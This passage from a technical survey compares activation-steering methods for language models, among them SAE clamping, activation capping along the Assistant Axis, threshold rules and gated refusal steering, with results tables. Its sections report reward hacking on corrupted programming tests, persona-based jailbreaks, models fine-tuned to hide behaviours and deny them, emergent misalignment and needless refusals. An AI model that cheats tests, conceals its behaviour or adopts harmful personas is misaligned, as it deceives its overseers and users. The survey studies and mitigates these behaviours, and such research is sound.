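| Addition | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Clamp | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.093 |
| Clamp low values only | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

In AxBench, clamping scored lower than addition at every layer, but its score doubled from the smaller model to the larger one and nearly matched addition's at layer 31. Its win rate against addition across concepts was 41.6% overall and 49.2% at that layer, counting ties as half a win. The paper reports an average score of 0.088 for clamping, which doesn't match its four individual scores for the method.

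Clamping only values below the target brought no significant benefit over clamping all values, as expected given that features are sparse. The two clamps differ only where a feature's activation is already above the target. AxBench set its targets at 0.4 to 100 times the feature's highest recorded activation, and few tokens can exceed that. The result therefore has little bearing on one-sided clamps for projections, because projections commonly lie on both sides of a target.

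A later attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude came to the opposite conclusion about clamping. It used Llama 3.1 8B, a feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 of 32, and the same three ratings from a different judge model. The first experiments used addition. Low coefficients had no effect, and high ones made the model produce strings such as "E E E E". Steering worked only in a narrow range between these, around half the typical length of an activation at that layer, or about twice the feature's highest recorded value. Anthropic had reported using 5 to 10 times the highest value for its own features, which would almost always have produced gibberish on Llama.

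No single coefficient worked for every prompt. At a coefficient of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but when asked for business ideas, it did not obviously mention the tower. At 11, its business ideas included the tower, but it answered "Who are you?" with repetitive nonsense.

Clamping the Eiffel Tower feature at the coefficient that worked best for addition made the tower appear more often, without lowering relevance or fluency. Penalizing repetition and making word selection less random then improved fluency. Steering two or eight Eiffel Tower features at once added little, perhaps because they duplicated one another.

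### Testing the explanations

Llama and Gemma may respond differently to clamping, and the doubling between the two Gemma models suggests that size matters. But Jørgensen and Hansen later clamped features in Gemma 2 9B with good results, and couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well using another public set of SAEs. So it isn't simply true that clamping suits Llama and not Gemma, and the SAE may matter as much as the model.

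The Eiffel Tower is probably easier to work into an answer than a typical AxBench concept. The AxBench list came from automatic labelling and contains many concepts about particular words and symbols. Results from plain prompts support this. A prompt asking for the tower scored 1.67 on Llama, while prompts for the AxBench concepts averaged 1.07 on Gemma 2 9B, though the comparison is rough because the judges and models differ. An easier concept helps explain why the Llama scores were higher, but not why clamping beat addition, since both methods steered towards the same concept.

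The model may react to an unwanted Eiffel Tower by turning on features that push against it. A clamp on SAE strengths wouldn't correct for this, because a strength cannot fall below zero. If something pushes the activation away from the tower direction, the encoder still returns zero and the clamp makes the same edit as addition. A projection clamp could compensate, because projections can be negative. Neither kind could stop later layers from cancelling the edit. Nobody has yet looked for the suppressing features.

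AxBench found a large gap between the results of clamping and addition. This is odd, because most features are off on most tokens, so the two methods should give similar results. The reason may be the paper's printed formula, which uses the raw output of the encoder weights as the feature's strength, before the step that sets weak values to zero. If the experiments followed the formula literally, the clamp would have changed activations by an irregular amount wherever the feature was off, even with a target near zero.

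This would also fit *AxBench*'s finding that very small targets had much the same effect as very large ones, making the concept appear more often and the answers less relevant. A correctly calculated clamp with a small target should do almost nothing on tokens where the feature is off. However, the code may include the step that the formula omits, in which case the gap remains unexplained.

The Eiffel Tower experiment compared the two rules on one concept at one coefficient, with answers of up to 512 tokens, four times the length in AxBench. Longer answers give the feature more time to activate on its own once the tower is in the text, which is when the rules differ. AxBench provides much broader evidence, covering 2,000 combinations of concept and layer, but without a check on its calculation, it doesn't settle which rule is better.

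### Better features

The features scored low in *AxBench* under both addition and clamping, so the features themselves may have been poor. *AxBench* tested this by using labelled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept. These features steered no better than the originals, scoring 0.157 against 0.165 under addition.

Jørgensen and Hansen had more success in May 2026 with a different selection method. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users label their questions with tags such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of tokens in each post that activated the feature, and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, removed features that scored badly on a separate predictor of steering ability, and took the 50 best matches from each forum.

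They then clamped these features at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B, choosing the strength separately for each feature, and scored the answers by the AxBench method. In AxBench, LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights, had scored around 0.6 on that model. For several forums, the features performed about as well. Randomly chosen features with their original labels did about as badly as AxBench had reported.

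A steered answer can score fairly well even when it includes irrelevant content. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which earned 1.5 out of 2. With a feature for China turned up, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing, and scored zero for ignoring the question.

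Part of the improvement came from easier concepts, since prompts also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the AxBench labels. But the selected features still steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels, so feature selection also helped. The predictor of steering ability added only a little improvement, and SAEs with more active features per token worked about as well as sparser ones.

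The results support a limited version of the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. AxBench started from a list of concepts and measured how well each method could produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the concepts that their SAEs represented best and tested those, so someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find no good feature for it. They tested only clamping, so their results show that it can work well in Gemma 2 9B, but not that it works better than addition.

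### SAE-targeted steering

Another approach is to choose a steering vector by its measured effects and ignore the feature's label. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) first measured how each feature's direction changes a model's writing. They added the direction at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, generated 896 short texts, and fed these back through the model without steering. They then used an SAE to measure the average strength of every feature on these texts, and subtracted the averages for unsteered texts to get the effect of adding the direction.

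Some feature directions promote something other than what the feature activates on. One feature activates on the names of months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but adding its direction made the model write the digits of years, which usually come next. Another activates on the word "say" and promotes "hello". A researcher who relied on the features' labels would have expected the model to write months in the first case and to talk more about saying things in the second.

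To design better vectors, Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 directions from a larger SAE. They set the strength of each so that it worsened the model's predictions by the same amount. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects y of any steering vector x:

y = xM + b

Each column of the matrix M belongs to one feature. The column M_j is the direction that, according to the formula, raises feature j most for its length. The vector b contains the effects that steering tends to have whatever the direction, such as changes in features that are on in almost all text. The vector for feature j is

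s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

rescaled to length one. The first term aims at the wanted feature, and the second moves away from the general effects of steering.

The formula doesn't explicitly penalise effects on other features, but Chalnev and colleagues suggest that the training data does so indirectly. A direction that disturbs many features worsens the model's predictions quickly, so it entered the data at a low strength and had only a small measured effect on any one feature. They also tried to calculate the vector that would produce exactly the wanted effects, but it averaged 0.120 on the 2B model, where their formula reached 0.360.

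Those scores come from nine topics, including anger, London and weddings. The base models, which had no training as assistants, continued the words "I think" for 32 tokens. A judge model rated the presence of the topic and the coherence of the text from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged each set of ratings, rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1, and multiplied the two to get the score. The table gives the average over the nine topics, using the best strength for each vector.

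| Vector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the SAE feature | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Difference of means | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| SAE-targeted vector | 0.360 | 0.338 |

On the smaller model, the SAE-targeted vectors were best for seven of the nine topics. The gap was largest for London, where neither of the other vectors got the model to mention the city, even at high strengths. On the larger model, the difference-of-means vectors beat the SAE-targeted vectors on four topics, so the advantage of SAE targeting may shrink in larger models.

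At moderate strengths, the SAE-targeted vectors raised coherence ratings slightly above those of unsteered text, apparently because of the second term in the formula. That term also filled the text with proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the judge may have given higher ratings for these nouns rather than for better coherence. At strengths well above the best one, the London vector produced text only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

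SAE-targeted steering improves the steering direction but keeps the drawbacks of an additive shift, because it adds its vector everywhere without clamping any features. It also requires an SAE with a feature for the target concept. The SAE for the larger model had no feature specific to London, so the researchers had to combine three others (large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom).

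### Comparison with a plain prompt

Prompting is the obvious alternative for making a model mention something. In *AxBench*, a second model wrote a prompt for each concept, and these prompts averaged 0.71 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.07 on Gemma 2 9B. Adding SAE features scored about 0.16 on the smaller model and 0.17 on the larger one, even though the larger model was much better at following instructions.

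The Eiffel Tower experiment had a similar result. Its best additive setting scored 0.44, compared with 1.67 for a prompt that told the model to mention the tower in every answer. Clamping and changing how the software picked words improved the results but did not close the gap.

Jørgensen and Hansen came closer to matching prompts. Their selected features got the concept into the text almost as often, but prompts still had higher overall scores. They consider the comparison somewhat unfair, because developers train chat models to follow prompts but not to cope with clamped features. They describe feature steering as a controlled form of damage, more useful for finding out what a feature does than for running a product. Chalnev and colleagues did not include prompts in their comparison.

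On political questions, the effects of prompts also spread to other topics. Durmus gave Claude 3 Sonnet five prompts about abortion, ranging from strong support for abortion rights to strong opposition. The share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 12.8% to 83%, and the share of anti-immigration answers from 16.3% to 51.5%, so the prompts shifted answers on immigration about half as much as answers on abortion. Clamping the anti-abortion feature shifted answers on immigration 43% as much as answers on abortion, so the model seems to associate the two topics under either method.

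O'Brien and colleagues' results are more favourable to steering if only refusal matters. Clamping their second feature made Phi-3 Mini refuse 79.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 69.5% under the system prompt, with similar refusal rates for safe requests. On XSTest, whose safe questions contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", clamping caused fewer needless refusals than the prompt (34.4% against 55.2%). But it lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by 11 points, compared with less than one point for the prompt.

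## Correcting only activations that fall outside a range

An additive shift changes the activation at every token, and a two-sided clamp changes it at every token whose projection isn't already at the target. A rule can avoid many of these changes by measuring the projection first and editing the activation only if the projection is on the wrong side of a limit. The rules below test the same projection that they correct, so they need no separate signal, such as the subject of the prompt, to trigger the edit.

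### Capping, target and mirror

Activation capping raises every projection below a limit τ to that limit:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − ρ)v

Steer-to-target sends every projection below the decision boundary m to a target s, usually well above the boundary:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m, otherwise h′ = h

Steer-to-mirror moves a token by a multiple of its distance from the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v if ρ < m, otherwise h′ = h

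With α = 1, a token that starts below the boundary ends up the same distance above it. The table shows the results of applying the three rules to the four tokens, with the boundary at 0.

| Token | Original projection | Capping, τ = 1 | Steer-to-target, s = 3 | Steer-to-mirror, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

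None of the rules moves C or D, so all of the movement goes to tokens that need it, compared with 79% for the two-sided clamp and 50% for addition. This result depends on the test being right about all four tokens and on the choice of limit, since a limit of 1 would raise an in-range token at 0.5.

Capping never reverses the order of two tokens, but it can give them the same value, as it does with A and B. Steer-to-target moves A and B above C. Steer-to-mirror reverses the order of all tokens below the boundary, so A, which expresses honesty least, ends up above B and C. If later layers respond to how strongly a token expresses honesty, they receive a distorted ranking.

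Steer-to-target also jumps at the boundary. A token with a projection of −0.01 moves to 3, while one at 0.01 is unchanged, so two almost identical projections end up about 3 units apart. The other two rules have no jump, because their corrections shrink to zero as the projection approaches the limit.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced activation capping to keep chat models in their usual character. They had three models answer questions in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. A judge model picked out the answers in which the model fully played its role. The axis is the model's average activation when answering as itself minus the average over these roles, so a high projection onto it means the model is behaving like its default Assistant.

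The researchers then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The projection stayed in the Assistant's usual range when the user wanted help with code or writing, but fell when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. Since the projection falls in only some conversations, it is natural to correct it only when it is low.

A low projection doesn't always mean harmful behaviour, though. In conversations that assigned a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, the first turn's projection correlated at only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Responses near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful, so a cap keeps the model in a safe region, but it also moves some harmless characters.

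### Choosing the limit and the layers

To choose the limit τ, Lu and colleagues took 912,000 samples of the models answering as themselves or in other roles. They tried setting it at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. The percentiles seem to be counted from the Assistant end of the axis, since they treat the 1st percentile as a stricter cap than the 25th.

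The chosen limit is close to the Assistant's mean projection. Many ordinary Assistant activations must lie below that mean, so the cap moves them too, though mostly by small amounts. In the four-token example, such a limit corresponds to τ = 3, which would raise C from 2 to 3. The method is therefore less selective in practice than a cap at the edge of the normal range.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) instead sets a minimum for the cosine between the activation and a direction for coherent English, so the limit does not depend on the activation's length. The minimum lies midway between the tails of two distributions, one from text that describes a concept and one from text that acts it out.

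Capping one layer was not enough to produce useful effects, possibly because later layers restore some of what the cap removes. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, using a separate axis for each layer. Capping several layers in a row is less drastic than adding a shift at each one, because each cap acts only if the projection is still below that layer's limit, while the shifts would accumulate in the residual stream.

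### Results against persona-based attacks

The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a persona likely to comply with a harmful request, such as a criminal or an extremist. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a persona.

Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in both Qwen and Llama. Given the original success rates, about 26% to 35% of the attacks would still work. The researchers ran four capability benchmarks: IFEval, GSM8K, MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. They found no overall loss, and some settings slightly improved some scores.

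These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the best setting using the same attacks and benchmarks they used to report its results. Adding a vector towards the Assistant at one middle layer also reduced harmful answers, but they report capability scores for capping and not for addition. The study therefore shows that capping works, but not that it beats an additive shift of comparable effect.

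The researchers also replayed whole conversations with the cap on. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and began to hint at suicide, and the unsteered model's replies endorsed the wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, the replies identified the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. The user's messages were the same in both versions, so we can't tell from the replay how a person would have reacted to the changed answers.

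Capping along the main axis of variation among the roles reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis, even though the two directions have a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer. Lu and colleagues note that they tested no frontier or reasoning models, that simulated users may not behave like real ones, and that part of the Assistant's character may not lie along any single direction.

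### Later work on drift and capping

Drift also occurs in coding work, at least by a different measure. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, some with more than 2,000 user turns. The researchers copied a session partway through and asked the model in the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that would normally deny having preferences might name Python and explain why it loved it. On a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like behaviour, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after one representative session than after meaningless filler text of the same length.

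This doesn't directly contradict the finding in *The Assistant Axis* that coding conversations were stable, because Lu and colleagues measured activations during the coding work, whereas Ding and colleagues judged answers to personal questions afterwards. Inserting a short exchange that reminded each model of its role restored the usual behaviour in nearly all the models measured.

A steering direction can shift the projection merely because it overlaps with the axis, so a shift doesn't by itself show that the intervention has changed the model's persona. *Many Are My Names* (2026) raises this problem for a similar axis it builds between the Assistant and other personas, and uses random directions to estimate how much of a shift the overlap alone would explain.

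*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of capping and addition. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. They also gave it the original problems to check whether it could still program.

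Their main direction is a difference of means that points towards hacking, so here the cap lowers high projections, which is the same rule with v reversed. They steered every reasoning token at layer 35 and ran each of 30 problems twice per setting.

| Setting | Hacked the tests | Submitted honestly | Solved the original problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
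| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Add −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Add −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Prompt with rules against hacking | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Capping and addition both worked, and the differences in problems solved are too small to mean much with 60 runs per setting. Meek and colleagues found that capping changed the activations less, so it was more selective inside the network but had no measurable benefit in the output. The best result in the study came from adding a vector trained to make honest statements likely. This eliminated hacking, and the model solved 82% of the original problems.

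The researchers also took a direction for reasoning that cites the rules against hacking, and raised projections onto it that fell below a limit. At the highest limit, the hacking rate was 10%, compared with 3% when they added the same direction. Correcting only low projections therefore doesn't always work better than adding the same vector.

Limits may need adjusting for each kind of text. When Meek and colleagues moved from code to ordinary written requests, the distribution of projections changed, and they used 91 of their 400 examples to choose new settings. The unsteered model hacked 42% of the remaining requests, and 4% of its answers were degenerate. With the strongest cap, hacking fell to 18% and degenerate answers rose to 8%. With the strongest addition, hacking fell to 6% and degenerate answers rose to 11%.

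### Restoring honesty and compassion

Herbster and colleagues introduced steer-to-target and steer-to-mirror and compared them with addition. In their tests, a malicious system prompt told the model either to hide its own failures or to be dismissive towards people in distress, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion while the prompt stayed in place. They used 112 scenarios to test honesty and 40 to test compassion.

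For each rule, they chose the layer and strength that best restored the behaviour while keeping coherence to at least 90% of its normal level. Each cell below gives the behaviour score, then the coherence score, both out of 100.

| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, unsteered | 93, 95 | 81, 94 | 94, 95 | 83, 95 |
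| Malicious prompt, unsteered | 24, 94 | 25, 88 | 31, 94 | 20, 91 |
| Addition | 75, 89 | 78, 87 | 80, 93 | 71, 95 |
| Steer-to-target | 77, 87 | 75, 91 | 66, 92 | 77, 95 |
| Steer-to-mirror | 62, 89 | 71, 95 | 54, 93 | 78, 95 |

Addition restored honesty about as well as steer-to-target on Llama and much better on Qwen. Steer-to-mirror restored honesty least effectively on both models. Testing each token before steering therefore didn't make steering more effective at producing the intended behavior, except for compassion on Qwen.

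The strengths were large. For honesty, the additive rule used α = 4, which adds four times the distance between the class means and would be a shift of 24 in the four-token example. Steer-to-mirror also used α = 4, which would move A to 28 and B to 7 in that example. Steer-to-target used a target 36 standard deviations above the mean of the honest class, though these are standard deviations of whole-response averages, which vary less than single-token values.

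The threshold rules changed activations on only some tokens, but they pushed those activations far outside the normal range. The activations still ended up much closer to the honest distribution than under addition, with an average displacement about a third as large.

Much of the benefit came from steering the prompt as well as the response. When the researchers steered only the response tokens, honesty on Llama reached just 38 to 42, depending on the rule. They suggest that editing the prompt's activations weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer.

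### What the rules cost in capability

The threshold rules are better mostly because they preserve more of the model's performance. Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering, and the table shows its accuracy with steering at the chosen settings.

| Rule | Steering towards honesty | Steering towards compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | about 69% | about 75% |
| Steer-to-target | 65.8% | 78.3% |
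| Steer-to-mirror | 78.9% | 82.1% |

Steer-to-mirror lost the least under both compassion and honesty steering. Steer-to-target lost less than addition under compassion but more under honesty. On Qwen, both threshold rules stayed within about 2.5 points of the unsteered score. Addition also lowered Llama's results on two tests of open-ended answers, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, while steer-to-mirror kept them close to normal.

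Part of steer-to-mirror's advantage on Llama may come from weaker steering, since it also restored less honesty and compassion. The compassion result on Qwen is better evidence of an advantage, because the method scored highest on compassion there with almost no loss of capability.

Herbster and colleagues then tested a behaviour they had not used to develop the rules. The malicious prompt instructed the model to insult people, and steering was meant to make it civil again. On Llama, all three rules raised the civility score from 20 to between 79 and 85, close to the normal score of 89.

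The researchers compared the steered model's answers on AlpacaEval with those of the unsteered model, so a 50% win rate would mean no loss. With addition, the steered model won 37% of comparisons at α = 1 and 6% at α = 3, the strength used to restore civility. Across all the strengths they tried, it won 44% to 51% with steer-to-target and 49% to 53% with steer-to-mirror. They measured civility at layer 26 and win rates at layer 29, so the two sets of results don't describe exactly the same intervention, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

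The threshold rules also worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than addition did. The extra test added almost no time. Llama took about 61 milliseconds per token with any of the rules, the same as without steering.

### Neutral text near the honesty boundary

Steer-to-target lost 16 points on MMLU in the Llama case mentioned earlier, where a boundary learned only from reports about failures also catches ordinary text.

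Extending the example slightly shows why steer-to-target suffers most. Suppose a text has one token like A and nineteen harmless tokens. Seventeen of these nineteen lie above 1, but two lie at −0.2, just on the wrong side of the boundary.

- Steer-to-target with s = 3 moves A by 7 and the two harmless tokens by 3.2 each, so only 52% of the movement goes to A.
- Capping at 1 moves A by 5 and the harmless tokens by 1.2 each, which gives 68%.
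- Steer-to-mirror with α = 1 moves A by 8 and the harmless tokens by 0.4 each, which gives 91%.

Small errors in the boundary have little effect on steer-to-mirror because it barely moves tokens close to the boundary. The share of its movement that goes to A stays at 91% for any α, since α scales all the corrections equally. Steer-to-target gets worse as the target gets more distant, and with s = 20, only 37% of its movement goes to A.

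On Qwen, honesty steering with steer-to-target lowered MMLU accuracy by no more than about 0.6 points. Herbster and colleagues therefore attribute the loss on Llama to where that model's boundary lies rather than to a flaw in the rule. This explanation is plausible, but it means nobody can assume the rule is safe on a new model without checking where neutral text falls.

One remedy would be to lower the boundary. In the example, a boundary at −0.5 would leave the two harmless tokens unchanged and still correct B at −1. In a real model, neutral and dishonest text may overlap, in which case a lower boundary would miss some dishonest tokens. Adding ordinary text to the classifier's training examples could help find a better compromise. Tuning the boundary looks worthwhile on Llama, although Herbster and colleagues count it as an advantage that the classifier supplies the boundary with no extra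 setting to tune.

### Repetition over several turns

To test longer conversations, the researchers had a steered copy of the model with the malicious prompt play the assistant and an unsteered copy play the user. The honesty test had 20 conversations of five turns, in which the user asked about a different hidden part of a failure each time. The compassion test had 40 conversations of ten turns with a user in distress.

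All three rules maintained the behaviour throughout the ten turns. On Llama, coherence remained stable in the honesty conversations under all three rules. In the compassion conversations, it declined with addition but remained stable with the threshold rules.

Addition produced the most repetition in both tests, followed by steer-to-target and then steer-to-mirror. In the honesty conversations, the model steered with steer-to-mirror repeated sentences and phrases from earlier turns about as often as the unsteered model did with an honest prompt. The methods differed most clearly within single responses in the compassion test. The share of repeated four-word sequences rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn with addition, rose less with steer-to-target, and hardly changed with steer-to-mirror.

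These results fit the idea that pushing every token, whether or not it needs correcting, does cumulative harm. But they don't isolate that effect, because the rules differed in strength as well as in which tokens they moved. With an additive rule weak enough to match steer-to-mirror's compassion score, the model might also have repeated itself less.

### Honesty outside the training scenarios

Herbster and colleagues also tested the honesty direction on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The direction transferred well to these situations, which were unlike the ones that had produced it, and the choice of rule made little difference. Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with steer-to-target, 77.1% with addition and 75.5% with steer-to-mirror. On Qwen, all three rules raised the score from 63.2% to between 76% and 79%.

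AuditBench contains models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. An AI investigator has to discover the behaviour, and may use tools such as steering. The investigator succeeded 42% to 44% of the time without steering, 35% to 39% with the benchmark's original honesty vector, and 83% to 91% with the new direction and either threshold rule. The new tool changed both the direction and the rule, so the improvement can't be credited to the threshold alone.

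The researchers also tested emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had this effect on Llama, and the researchers steered the fine-tuned model with the direction from the original model.

| Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning | With steer-to-target | With steer-to-mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
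| MASK honesty | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |

The correction raised honesty well above its original level, so the old direction still worked after the weights had changed. But it only partly repaired the broader damage, and more than a fifth of the answers remained misaligned.

### When bluffing is part of the role

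*Among Us* is a game in which a few impostors try to win by deceiving the other players, the crewmates. Herbster and colleagues had copies of Llama play every role and steered only the two impostors towards honesty. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with steer-to-target and to 80% with steer-to-mirror. Steering also raised the crewmates' win rate on Qwen.

The researchers left addition out of this test, arguing that the threshold rules don't harm capability, so a change in the win rate must come from honesty rather than worse play. That argument is weak for steer-to-target, which had lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points when steering towards honesty. Steer-to-mirror lowered it by only about 3, so its 80% is better evidence that the impostors lost because they had become more honest.

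Whether this counts as a success depends on what the user wanted. The test showed that the direction reduces strategic deception. But all the players know that impostors lie, and an impostor has to bluff to play its part. A person who had asked the model for a good game would find most of these corrections disruptive. The rule couldn't account for this because it tests only whether a projection lies below m, regardless of the reason.

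Fiction raises the same problem. Meek and colleagues had Qwen write short stories in which someone asks the main character a question that the character has a reason to answer dishonestly. Adding a reward-hacking direction, learned from cheating on programming tests, made the characters lie more often, and subtracting it made them lie somewhat less. This experiment used addition, but a cap on the same direction could also change what characters say when writing a lying character raises the projection above the limit.

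The Assistant Axis may be open to the same objection. Requests for a particular literary voice were among the messages that lowered the projection in the simulated conversations, and none of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play. With the cap on, Qwen still played a corrupt information broker but refused the harmful requests or offered ethical alternatives. This is appropriate when the user wants a fake passport, but may not be when a novelist is writing the broker's dialogue.

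## Deciding when, where and how strongly to intervene

A cap on an honesty direction can't tell a bluff in a game from a lie to a customer, because it tests only the projection that it corrects. A gate can use a different signal, such as the subject of the request. A gated additive rule has the form

h′ = h + g(h) × αv

where g(h) is 0 for no edit, 1 for the full edit, or something in between. Other methods edit only some entries of the activation, or reshape the correction so that it disturbs less.

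### Switching steering on by subject

Adding a refusal vector to every activation makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch. Their method, CAST, uses one vector, v, to produce refusals and a second, the condition vector c, to detect harmful requests. The gate is

g(h) = 1 if cos(h, h_c) > θ, otherwise 0

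where h_c is the part of h that lies along c, and θ is a threshold. At some layers the comparison works better the other way round, with steering on when the cosine is below θ.

The cosine between an activation h and its projection onto c, h_c, equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. The gate therefore measures how closely h aligns with the line through c, regardless of which way h points along it. In practice, the researchers first apply a squashing function, tanh, to h_c. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the best gate checked the cosine at layer 7 and turned steering on when it was below 0.048. This gate treated a request as harmful when its activation was roughly perpendicular to the "harmful" vector, so the vector's name is a poor guide to what the gate detects.

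To find c, the researchers generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction from the public Alpaca dataset. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt and took the direction of greatest variation. They then searched for the layer, threshold and comparison that best separated the two groups. They tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows how often three of the models refused without steering and with CAST.

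| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

These are good results, but the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, and the harmful test prompts covered the same categories as the harmful training prompts. The test therefore shows only that the gate works on familiar kinds of request.

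A developer can also combine conditions to switch refusal on for hate speech or legal questions, or reverse the comparison so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Reversal worked better for subjects that differ clearly from other subjects. For example, a model restricted to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses CAST as a baseline and, following CAST's official implementation, checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. One decision then covers the whole response, so the gate can't react if the response becomes harmful halfway through.

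### When few requests need correction

A gate with low error rates can still be wrong most of the times it acts if few requests need correction. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests need correction, and a gate catches 95% of them but also acts on 5% of the others. It then acts on 19 requests that need correction and 49 that don't.

| | Gate acts | Gate does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 requests that need correction | 19 | 1 |
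| 980 requests that don't | 49 | 931 |

Of the gate's 68 interventions, 49 (72%) are unneeded. If half of all requests needed correction, only 5% of the same gate's interventions would be unneeded. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts therefore makes a gate look far more precise than it would be in ordinary use. When 2% of requests need correction, this gate's false-alarm rate would have to be below 1.9% for most of its interventions to be justified.

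The results for Hermes 2 Pro are similar. If 2% of requests were harmful, then in every 1,000 requests CAST would refuse about 13 more harmful ones and about 14 more harmless ones.

The gate is still much better than steering every request, because it spares 931 of the 980 requests that would otherwise be disturbed unnecessarily. It also allows a stronger edit. The gated edit unnecessarily disturbs one-twentieth as many requests, so it could do up to 20 times as much harm to each before the total harm matched that of steering everything.

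### Scaling the edit for each token

A switch treats a borderline case like a clear one. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the switch with a probability. Their method, DSAS, works with any steering rule T:

h′ = (1 − p) × h + p × T(h), with p = σ(w · h + b)

Here p is a classifier's estimated probability that the token's activation belongs to unwanted text. If T is addition, the formula reduces to h′ = h + pαv. Suppose the classifier gives tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.98, 0.73, 0.12 and 0.01 of being dishonest. A shift of 3 then moves them by 2.94, 2.19, 0.36 and 0.03, so 93% of the movement goes to A and B, the tokens that should be shifted, compared with 50% without the gate. Token A still ends up below the boundary, at −1.06, because the gate can only weaken the shift.

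The classifier learns to distinguish unwanted text from a separate control set of neutral text that steering should leave alone. The control set matters when the wanted behaviour is narrow. If the wanted examples are all refusals, a classifier trained only on those and unwanted text might flag a cake recipe for correction.

For toxicity, the researchers used 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic ones as targets and 32 as controls. A classifier could separate so few sentences by chance because each activation has thousands of entries, so they first reduced each activation to five dimensions. The table shows the toxicity score of the models' completions, as a percentage. For each method, it uses the steering strength that lowered toxicity most while keeping perplexity within 5% and MMLU accuracy within 3% of the unsteered model. LinEAS learns a separate scaling and shift for each entry of the activation.

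| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Addition with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
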